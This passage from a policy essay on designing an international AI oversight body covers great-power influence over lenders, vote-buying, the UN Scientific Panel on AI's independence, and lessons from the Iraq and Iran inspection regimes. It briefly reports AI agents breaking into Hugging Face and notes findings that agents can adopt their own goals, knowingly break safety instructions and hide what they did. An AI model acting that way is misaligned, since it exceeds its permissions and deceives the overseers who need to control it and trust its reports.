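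The list also has only two African countries and none from Latin America. WAICO, the Chinese-backed organisation founded two months earlier, started with ten African members as well as Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In the same week as the declaration, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged countries of the Global South to use their own platforms so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", quoted in Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’: Jaishankar As World Leaders Seek Global Oversight*. Many developing countries evidently want an AI body, but they may not want one that Europeans designed for them.

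The sponsors differ on where to put the body. According to the Romanian site DC News, relaying a Politico interview, President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the body merely for being under the UN. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused. Both groups are also much smaller than the UN, and most of the countries that want an equal vote would have no seat of their own in either. Moving the work there to attract Washington would therefore reduce support for the project in Africa and Latin America.

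Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu*, citing the Norwegian government's website, reports that leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up on 28 October. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states are now to discuss possible international mechanisms.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France announced a separate text, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed it along with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to give early warning of dangers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI*, which counts seven companies, says a public directory would hold the non-sensitive evaluation results and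 the French announcement set no timetable or penalties. A government with no testers would therefore see only the results that others had judged non-sensitive.

### How influence gets round formal rules

The claim that powerful states can steer an international body regardless of its rules is hard to test, because officials rarely record giving in to pressure. Some of the best evidence comes from lending by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

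Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for political influence on lending by studying membership of the UN Security Council. Ten of the council's fifteen seats go to elected members, which serve for two years and cannot run for immediate re-election. A country's vote therefore becomes valuable to the major powers when its term starts and loses that value when the term ends, while its economic needs may hardly change. If the loans it receives rise and fall with its term, need is unlikely to be the full explanation.

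*Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) compared 157 countries between 1970 and 2004. After allowing for economic and political differences, it found that countries received more World Bank projects while they were on the UN Security Council, although the loans were no larger. *Global Horse Trading* (2009) covered 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that council members were more likely to take part in an IMF programme. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same three researchers, examined up to 314 IMF arrangements between 1992 and 2008 and found that council members' loans carried about 30 per cent fewer conditions.

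Elections to the council are not random, and a government that campaigns hard for a seat may also be good at negotiating loans. Comparing a country with itself at other times removes only some of that problem. The motive is also an inference, since the studies have no record of an American official telling the IMF to treat a borrower leniently. A lender also has a lot of discretion over terms, and an evaluator with a published pass mark might have less.

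Randall Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study what happened when borrowers broke their loan conditions. The IMF enforced its conditions less rigorously against governments with rich patrons. Stone measured these ties by American aid, membership of postcolonial organisations and voting at the UN. The size of the advantage varied with the kind of tie, so no single figure describes it, and each measure is an imperfect proxy for private lobbying by the patron.

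In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone argued that international organizations run on two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. The formal rules usually apply, and weaker states join because they do. But when a leading state thinks its vital interests are at stake, the others let it intervene informally because they would rather bend the rules than lose its support. The United States has about a sixth of the IMF's votes, far too few to approve a loan alone, but its officials can make their wishes known before staff bring a proposal to the board. If Stone is right, an AI inspectorate could follow its formal rules for ten years and then give way in the case that mattered most, such as when it found evidence of a secret American or Chinese training run.

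The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is a case with named officials and documents. It ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. After staff reported irregularities in 2020, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose investigators reviewed about 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

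The firm's September 2021 report found that China had been heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained about their rankings, and the Bank's leaders were seeking a capital increase in which they expected China to play a large part. Staff came under pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and her adviser. They revisited some of China's data, and the published edition kept China at 78th. The investigators also found improper changes that helped Saudi Arabia overtake Jordan as the most improved country in the 2020 edition. The Bank abandoned the rankings on the day it released the findings.

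Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. WilmerHale did not establish that anyone in Beijing had ordered the change, and one scandal cannot show how common such changes are. But China held less than 5 per cent of the votes at the World Bank, and no vote was involved. Managers seem to have anticipated what an important contributor wanted. Non-frontier states fear this kind of capture, and giving each state one vote would do little to prevent it.

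### Votes for sale

Frontier states can also find their best reply in the Security Council studies. If a temporary seat brings easier loans, somebody is probably buying votes, and non-frontier states are selling them. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it joined the council, and UN aid by 8 per cent. The rise in UN aid came mainly through the children's fund, UNICEF. The members of UNICEF's board have equal votes, but an American had always run the organisation.

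Something similar appears to happen in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele examined 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. They concluded that American aid bought support there, and that grants and general budget support worked best. Countries also receive aid because they are already friendly to the United States, so isolating the effect of aid on votes takes careful statistical work.

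The International Whaling Commission shows how equal votes can encourage members to recruit allies. Any state can join, and landlocked Mongolia and Mali did so and sided with Japan, which wanted to resume commercial whaling. In 2001 an official at Japan's fisheries agency told an Australian broadcaster that Japan used development aid to win support, which his government denied. Countries opposed to whaling also found landlocked allies, including Luxembourg and Austria. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a declaration against the ban on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32, but the ban survived because lifting it requires three quarters of the votes.

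A bloc can also shield a powerful state when there is no proof that anyone was paid for their vote. The UN Human Rights Council reserves 26 of its 47 seats for Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and each member has one vote. In October 2022 it voted on whether to debate a report by the UN's human rights office, which had found possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, China. The motion failed by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Some governments may have voted against it because they oppose public criticism of any single country, or feared they would be criticised next. Whatever their reasons, China avoided the debate in a council that allocates seats by much the same regional principle that developing countries want for an AI body.

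AI would give states that buy votes more to offer. The United States could promise chips or early access to a model, and China could promise data centres and training for officials. Either could also threaten to withdraw what it had already supplied, and after June 2026 few governments would dismiss that threat. A rule requiring separate majorities of frontier and non-frontier states would stop bought votes from overriding the frontier states, but it would not help a poor country vote against its supplier.

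Secret ballots might deter vote-buying, since a buyer could not check how the seller voted. Japan itself proposed them at the International Whaling Commission, arguing that small countries faced intimidation from opponents of whaling. But a secret ballot would also stop Kenyans from learning how their own government voted on the safety of the models they use.

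## The case for an independent body of experts

Frontier states want to control an AI body themselves, and many non-frontier states want an equal share of that control. Some researchers and officials prefer a body that no government controls. They argue that the body's findings help settle a dispute only if both sides believe them.

Suppose Chinese officials claim that a new American model can shut down a power grid, and American officials deny it. Neither government would trust the other's tests. If both trusted the same testers, they could stop arguing about what the model can do and discuss how to respond. Brazil, which can't test the model itself, would also learn whether its own grid was at risk.

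In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out a general theory of what states gain from an organisation with its own staff, given that they can bargain with each other directly. One gain is centralisation, since a permanent office can do work that governments would find slow and costly to arrange each time. The other is independence, meaning that the staff can use their own judgement within set limits. Independent staff can supply information or judge a dispute in a way that a government with a stake in the outcome could not.

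A powerful state has a selfish reason not to interfere with an international agency's work. If American officials could rewrite an agency's findings, other governments would treat those findings as American opinions, and the United States would gain little from having the agency. Abbott and Snidal argued that even partial independence is worth having. They did not expect it to be complete, because powerful members can interfere with an organisation, ignore it or close it down.

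The argument for an independent body of experts is weakest when a leading state thinks its vital interests are at stake, as in the cases Randall Stone described. Written rules make interference easier to spot and give staff grounds to refuse it, but they can't make that state value the agency's credibility above those interests.

Neutral experts may also struggle to be believed. Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) models a mediator trying to prevent a war. A mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not that is true, so neither side learns much from him. A mediator who favours one side can be more convincing when he advises that side to back down. By the same logic, AI experts who cared only about preventing disasters would have a reason to overstate a danger. A warning from an American institute about an American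 model might be more convincing than theirs. The experts' best answer is to publish their evidence and methods, so that readers don't have to guess at their motives.

### The UN panel's founding rules

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing thing to such a body, although it only assesses published research. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 by resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The main rules are as follows:

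- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join.
- Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of members, which the General Assembly appoints.
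- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
- They produce one summary report a year, plus briefs on subjects they choose. They may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their mandate.

The nationality cap was a late addition. A July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly text limited only shared affiliations, so the Secretary-General could have proposed ten Americans from ten universities. Under the final text, he must also consider nominations by governments, which the draft did not mention. These changes protected governments against each other's influence and gave them a small role in choosing the experts.

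Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The Assembly appointed his nominees despite US opposition, and in March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The nationality cap doesn't depend on where members work. Only two members are listed as American, but according to the biographies on the panel's *Panel Members* page, eight of the 40 work at American universities, including two at Princeton, the most the affiliation cap allows. Three more work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. More than a quarter of the panel therefore works for an American university or an American-owned company, including one of its African members, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in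 Kenya. A foreign scientist at an American university is not an American agent, and may understand her home country's needs far better than a diplomat would. But her grants, and perhaps her visa, depend on American institutions, and non-frontier states worry about this kind of dependence.

### Rules the panel has to write for itself

The resolution has no rules on how members should settle disagreements, who should review their drafts or when a member with an interest in the subject should step aside. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, explained for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the rest to the co-chairs and vice-chairs. On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, an assembly of all member states decides the rules.

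Letting scientists write their own rules keeps governments out, but it also lets the people the rules should restrain decide how strict they are. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), an implementing regulation, sets out a compromise for the expert panel that supports the EU's AI Act. Members adopt their rules by simple majority and review them at least every two years, and the rules must cover voting. However, the panel's secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them, which gives officials some power over the experts.

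The UN panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure since its first meeting. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that members have promised, under UN regulations, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel's *FAQ* adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. These are the right promises, but officials could quickly rewrite a web page without the General Assembly approval needed to change a resolution.

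The secretariat is a particular weakness. Oweke says governments did not want to entrust it to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and meant to draw on expertise from across the UN. But that office coordinates the secretariat, and staff from other UN agencies play supporting roles. It also helped review the candidates, and two of its officials handle the panel's fundraising and logistics. The office has its own policy aims, and its staff could reasonably hope for a report that favours a larger UN role in AI. The panel has taken one sensible precaution. The three people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to a separate institution, the United Nations University, on administrative matters.

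### The Umeå critique

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months' work that included one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. A week later, five researchers connected with Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

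Their most concrete complaint is that the panel disclosed too little about its funding and its members' interests. The panel thanked four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. It did not publish how much each gave, whether they gave cash or help in kind, or what conditions they set. It also published no declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their interests but doesn't require anyone to publish them, so the panel may have followed the rule even though outsiders can't check those interests.

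Tucker and colleagues also object to how the report handles disagreement. The panel describes its mandate as recording both scientific consensus and disagreement. Yet the members offered a "broad consensus" and added that no member was expected to endorse every point. A reader can't tell whether a given finding had 39 supporters or 21, or how the members resolved their differences.

The critics said explicitly that none of this is evidence of capture. Some of their other objections are more debatable. They questioned why the report gave so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some prominent members. Their objection was that the panel had not explained how it chose this focus. The escapes of AI agents that came to light later that month made the choice look more reasonable, but they don't resolve that objection.

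They proposed five remedies:

- Publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding what counts as consensus.
- Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence that outsiders submit and the panel's replies to expert comments.
- Set out competing scientific views side by side, with a stated level of confidence in each.
- Publish every member's interests and the size and conditions of every donation, and set up a standing committee that can require members to step aside.
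- Pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular product, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The panel could adopt the first three itself, while the others need action from member states and the UN. None of them would be new. The European Medicines Agency, for example, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interest. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings, and the climate panel has a committee that reviews confidential declarations.

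Publishing the deliberations is the riskiest proposal. A Russian or Chinese member who disagreed with his government might stay silent if his words would be published. The panel could avoid this by publishing the arguments and the number of members on each side, without naming them. Publishing declarations of interest is less risky, and the panel has little excuse for withholding them.

On 21 September the members' page still had only short biographies. Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline's claim that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" doesn't show that a donor changed a finding, but such an allegation is much harder to judge when the donations' amounts and conditions are unpublished. The panel does not seem to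 have replied publicly to the five proposals from Umeå. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report should inform a global dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel has a few months to adopt better rules before then.

### A brief about one company

The panel's first thematic brief, also released on 21 September, tested its independence more directly because it named OpenAI. It covered the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

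The panel's choice of subject and blunt writing suggest that it is not afraid of American companies. Still, the brief shows why the panel needs a rule on when members should step aside. One member works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and others work for OpenAI's competitors Google DeepMind and Meta. Critics could have blamed Microsoft's influence if the panel had cleared OpenAI, and OpenAI could blame its rivals' influence because the panel did not. The panel could have weakened both accusations by publishing who drafted the brief and who did not take part.

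The panel issued the brief quickly, as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Waiting a year for full review would have made the findings much less useful to governments deciding what to do about AI agents, so some loss of scrutiny was probably worth accepting. But the case for publishing panel members' interests is stronger when fewer outsiders have checked the text.

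Readers can also make too much of a member's employer. At an event on the day of the brief's release, Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Ressa, who has no such employer, also criticised apocalyptic talk, and Bengio, who has warned about AI for years, asked for a rational discussion that included the uncertainty. Barral's remark therefore need not mean that she was playing down the dangers of her company's products. A declaration of interests can alert readers to a possible bias, but they still have to judge the argument.

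### Who has the last word on the text

Four months before the General Assembly created the panel, three political scientists at Oxford proposed giving governments a limited say over the experts' text. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the annual report and a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, review it. The experts' wording would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but it could not remove a sentence on its own.

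Deleting a finding would take two thirds of the council's 40 votes, or 27. To delete one about an American company, the United States would need 26 other votes, and it found only one ally when it opposed the panel's membership. A large bloc could reach 27 more easily. If the council's seats matched the UN's membership, the developing countries' bloc would hold about 28 of them. Those countries often disagree with each other, and Morse and colleagues suggest reserving three or four seats for each region and making it a norm to include the leading AI states. American officials would still notice that the bloc could have enough votes to delete a finding.

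The council would also have to approve the whole report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen states could therefore withhold approval from a report that they lacked the votes to amend. Treating the experts' text as the default suggests that it should stand without the council's approval, but the founders would need to put this in writing, because a government with something to hide would accept having no report at all.

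The Oxford plan is stricter about company ties than the UN panel. It would exclude from its expert committee anyone who currently works for a company or government, or receives substantial consulting fees from one, but not former employees. The UN panel's members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank could not have served on this committee. The committee would lose people who know from daily work how companies build AI systems. To partly make up for this, each of four specialist working groups could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would have their own advisory council.

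The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments less power over the text than the Oxford plan does. Britain commissioned it after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023 and chose Bengio to chair it. An international panel advises the chair under published principles and procedures, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN could comment on drafts of the interim edition and record dissenting views, but the chair had full editorial control. Ireland's representative dissented, complaining that the general tone was "excessively negative".

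This arrangement makes it hard for a government to soften the text, and it lets readers see a government's objection without giving that government a veto. But it depends heavily on the chair, Bengio, and one government picked him and set the procedures. He now also helps lead the UN panel, so officials who think he is too pessimistic about AI may not accept its conclusions as independent confirmation of the earlier report. This would not be capture, and there is no evidence that he has imposed his views on either group, but governments would gain more from two reports with different leaders.

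Pouget and colleagues had recommended two reports. Governments would help write a broad UN report, slowly, so that they would feel bound by its conclusions. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on advanced AI outside the UN. Pouget and colleagues feared that a purely scientific process at the UN would produce weaker content on risk and no commitment from governments. The General Assembly chose something close to the design they had warned against. The brief on OpenAI suggests that the panel has so far avoided weak content. The fear that governments won't commit to its conclusions, which Oweke shares, is harder to dismiss.

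### Whether fair procedures win people's confidence

Supporters of written rules expect people to trust an organisation more when it makes decisions fairly. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested this in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), using a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied what people read about the procedures and results of organisations that deal with the economy, the climate and security. Both procedures and results affected whether people considered an organisation legitimate. Fair rules therefore seem to help, but they are unlikely to make people accept a body whose reports are useless.

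An organisation's reputation also depends on what others say about it. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021) tested how almost 10,000 people in Britain, Germany and the United States responded to messages praising or criticising five international organisations. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did, and messages from national governments and campaign groups had stronger effects than messages from the organisations themselves. If this holds for AI, a White House denunciation could do more damage to the UN panel's reputation than the panel could repair by explaining its procedures.

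People who read a short description in a survey may forget it by the next day, and most will never look up an agency's conflict-of-interest policy. Officials, journalists and business leaders are more likely to know how an organisation works. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed 599 such people about the IMF, the UN climate convention and the UN Security Council for *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2021). Those who were more satisfied with an organisation's democracy, fairness and effectiveness considered it more legitimate. But this was not an experiment, and someone who already likes the IMF may judge its procedures generously.

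All three studies measured opinions rather than what governments did. A government may join a body that its citizens distrust if staying out would mean losing access to markets, or reject a popular one if it has a secret to protect. The UN panel had no procedures for governments to judge when they voted on its members.

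## Whether multinational inspection teams stay impartial

Members of the UN panel read published research, but inspectors have to enter a company's building and see things it would rather keep private. To reassure the host, an international organisation can send inspectors from several countries who work for the organisation and not for their governments. If an American inspector wanted to overlook a violation at an American data centre, his Indian and Norwegian colleagues could object.

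Mixed teams are a good remedy for slanted findings, but they do little to prevent leaks, because each extra member is another person who might take a secret home.

### From recruitment to the site visit

Existing inspectorates follow broadly the same steps. If an AI agency copied them, a computer engineer from Chile would become an inspector as follows:

1. The agency hires her. Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main tests for staff, and asks the UN to recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible.
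2. She promises to serve only the organisation. Under Article 100, UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar rules in their own founding treaties.
3. The agency proposes her to the states she might inspect, and sends them her name, nationality, grade and qualifications. This begins the procedure called designation.
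4. Each state accepts or refuses her. It does not have to give a reason, and a refusal covers only its own territory.
5. When an inspection is due, the agency picks a team from the inspectors the state has accepted and tells the state who is coming.
6. The team visits the site, usually with escorts from the host government, and reports to headquarters. Senior officials decide what goes to the governing board.

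The director's handling of an inspection report matters as much as the earlier steps. Honest inspectors can write an accurate report that a nervous director then softens, much as World Bank staff revisited China's ranking under pressure from their superiors.

The three main inspection treaties differ on how much power the host has at the fourth and fifth steps.

| Body | If the state does not reply | If the state objects later | Nationals of the accusing and accused states |
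|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | No designation under the standard agreement; acceptance after three months under the later protocol | The agency withdraws the inspector and proposes another | No rule in the standard agreement |
| OPCW | Acceptance after 30 days | The objection takes effect after 30 days and cannot change a team already announced | Neither may join a challenge inspection |
| CTBTO (treaty not in force) | Acceptance after 30 days | As for the OPCW | Neither may join an on-site inspection |

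The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties give the host government less room to obstruct inspections. If it does not respond to a letter proposing an inspector, it is treated as having accepted that inspector. Once it has been notified of an inspection, it cannot reject any member of the team.

Those two treaties also bar nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team. An American inspector would hardly seem neutral about an American accusation, and Chinese officials could easily put pressure on a Chinese inspector with family in Beijing. The accusing state may ask to send an observer, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention the accused state can refuse, and the final report then records the refusal. The IAEA has less need for such a rule because most of its inspections are routine and don't follow an accusation.

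No member of the OPCW requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little record of how the nationality rule works in practice. The best evidence on how multinational teams behave in a hostile country comes from Iraq.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council imposed the inspections on a defeated country, so Iraq had no right to refuse particular inspectors.

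UNSCOM had no approved budget at first and borrowed nearly everything. Governments lent and paid almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane, repainted in UN colours, and other governments supplied helicopters and vehicles. Borrowing helped UNSCOM get its first team to Iraq within two months and brought in many countries' best specialists, especially in the early years.

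The deputy chairman was always an American. Charles Duelfer took the post in 1993 on secondment from the State Department. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), he said he saw himself partly as a link to Washington who could tell the Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekéus, what American officials really wanted. In 1997 Russia proposed five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council. The official who made the proposal was supposed to be acting in a personal capacity, but Duelfer thought he was clearly following instructions from Moscow.

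Asked how much of what UNSCOM learned had gone back to governments through their nationals, Duelfer replied, "Frankly, a lot." Inspectors had signed contracts promising not to take outside instructions or share information without permission, but he had no doubt that many talked when they got home.

Some of the sharing was legitimate. If UNSCOM wanted Russian experts to assess an Iraqi engine, it had to let them see the engine. Other exchanges were harder to classify. In Bahrain, where teams gathered before flying to Baghdad, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway. It offered inspectors maps, cameras and a secure room for planning surprise visits. Some inspectors stopped there again on the way out, and Duelfer accepted that the four governments learned things from talking to them.

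Duelfer denied that governments had planted spies on UNSCOM's staff, apart from one or two late exceptions that he described as political. He said UNSCOM asked governments for people with particular skills, and many came from national security establishments because nobody else employed missile experts: "The Red Cross doesn't have these things." His account is candid, but he was defending an organisation he had helped to run, and a government that receives such a request can easily choose an expert who will report back.

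In January and February 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence agencies had been involved in UNSCOM's work. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. On 2 March, The Washington Post reported that American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge.

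UNSCOM had done some interception of its own. Duelfer acknowledged that it had collected information from what he called the non-visual part of the spectrum, apparently radio signals, to see how Iraqi officials reacted to inspections. He considered this no different in principle from aerial photography. But UNSCOM was at least looking for hidden weapons, as the Security Council had asked, while the American operation served the United States, which had bombed Iraq in December 1998. Iraqi officials had long complained that inspectors were gathering data for hostile purposes, and they could now cite American newspaper reports to support that complaint.

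None of this shows that UNSCOM's findings were false. UNMOVIC later considered the inspections largely successful, and Iraq had in fact hidden a biological weapons programme. The clearest case of a slanted report in Duelfer's account favoured Iraq. In 1995 Iraqi officials offered to tell the truth about biological weapons if UNSCOM's June report was positive about missiles and chemical weapons. UNSCOM made the report positive enough, over the objections of Duelfer and others, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had directed much of Iraq's weapons work, defected, and UNSCOM learned that Iraq had been hiding much more. A team with a perfect balance of nationalities could have made the same deal.

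### UNMOVIC's reforms

The Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim how inspections might resume. The panel wanted UN employees to replace experts on loan wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. France, Russia and China abstained, as the Washington Institute noted, so the new body began without united support.

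Hans Blix, a Swede who had previously led the IAEA, chaired UNMOVIC. Under UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), most staff became UN employees bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter. The commission could accept experts free of charge from governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. UNSCOM's remaining staff had to compete with other applicants for the new jobs.

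The plan also tried to control the flow of intelligence. Governments could pass information only to the chairman or to one small office, whose head could share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. Intelligence was to move "one-way only", from governments to UNMOVIC. Yet the plan let staff ask governments for clarification and tell them what would be useful, and these requests could themselves reveal information. If an inspector asked the Americans about a particular warehouse, they would learn that UNMOVIC was interested in it.

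UNMOVIC trained its inspectors for several weeks, while UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days of training and the others no training. UNMOVIC also bought much of its own equipment and satellite imagery. The trained inspectors on its list came from more than 50 countries. UNMOVIC found that this variety helped it deal with Iraqi officials, who could not plausibly accuse every team of having a hidden agenda.

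Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq. Trevor Findlay, who directed a Canadian centre on treaty compliance, reviewed this work in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. Iraq did not keep inspectors out of any site, although it delayed surveillance flights and obstructed private interviews with scientists. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

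That finding was awkward for the United States and Britain, which were preparing to invade and insisted that Iraq still had such weapons, but the inspectors did not change it. Findlay supported a permanent UN inspectorate and was inclined to praise UNMOVIC, but later evidence supports his assessment. After the invasion, an American-led survey group, which Duelfer himself led in its final stage, spent more than six times as long in Iraq as UNMOVIC had and failed to overturn its conclusions.

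It is harder to say how much the new staffing rules contributed. Iraq opened its sites while American and British forces were gathering nearby, and the threat of invasion probably contributed more than the inspectors' contracts. Better training and three years of preparation also helped. But the rules made it harder for Iraq to dismiss the inspectors as foreign agents and made UNMOVIC's findings more useful to governments that doubted the case for war.

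The safeguards did not stop every leak. Blix told The Guardian in 2004 that, shortly before the war, an American official had shown him two photographs that he believed had come from inside UNMOVIC. He did not know whether an employee had handed them over or someone had broken into a secure fax.

Duelfer had predicted part of this problem. He thought UN employees were no less likely to leak than secondees and were harder to remove. If UNSCOM suspected a secondee, it could call his government and send him home within two days. UN staff could appeal, and the evidence against them was often a defector's word. Hussein Kamel, for example, had revealed that Iraq was paying one of UNSCOM's translators, and Duelfer later confirmed a second case involving someone on the UN payroll. UNMOVIC's fixed-term contracts helped somewhat because the chairman could decline to renew them, but a spy could still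 do a lot of damage before their contract expired.

UNMOVIC accepted that the one-way rule may also have led some governments to withhold information, because they like to know whether their information was any good and would hear nothing in return. An AI inspectorate would face the same reluctance if it depended on American intelligence to find secret Chinese data centres, or on Chinese intelligence to find American ones.

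UNMOVIC could not make governments act on what it found. It was still inspecting when the United States and Britain told it to expect war, and it withdrew its staff before finishing the work. Impartial inspectors can tell the Security Council what they find, but a government that has decided to go to war may not wait for them to finish.

### Iran removes experienced inspectors

Iraq complained that it could not keep spies out of the inspection teams. But Iran's conduct in 2023 shows the danger of giving a host country too much power to refuse inspectors.

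On 16 September 2023 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, announced that Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several inspectors. They made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran and included experts on enrichment, the process that concentrates uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. They had worked at Iran's enrichment plants. Iranian officials presented the step as a response to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which they accused of using the IAEA's board for political ends.

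Grossi condemned the decision as a serious blow to the agency's work but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Iran had used the same right in January 2007, when it barred 38 inspectors after the Security Council imposed sanctions. In late 2024, Iran said it would consider accepting four more experienced inspectors, but it did not accept them.

A state can weaken inspections without breaking the treaty by rejecting the most experienced inspectors. Iran's refusals did not end inspections, because the IAEA still had other inspectors who could enter the country. But a replacement needs time to learn what a plant looked like last year and which answers have changed since. UNMOVIC drew the same lesson from UNSCOM, whose new inspectors had spent much of their time learning about sites and people that their predecessors already knew.

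Under the standard safeguards agreement, the director-general can refer a host's repeated refusals of inspectors to the IAEA's board if the refusals impede inspections. This remedy is slow, and it sends the dispute to the governments whose behaviour the host is complaining about. The OPCW's 30-day delay would have given the IAEA a little time to train replacements, but Iran could still have removed the same people.

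An AI treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may refuse each year, or keep an inspector in place until the state has accepted someone with the same skills. The host would still need a quick way to remove a real spy, perhaps by showing its evidence to a few states that both sides trust. The treaty would also have to cover visas, because a state can formally accept an inspector and then deny her a visa. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States revoked the visas of Russian nuclear inspectors in June 2023, after Russia had stopped allowing American inspections.

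### Why a larger team leaks more

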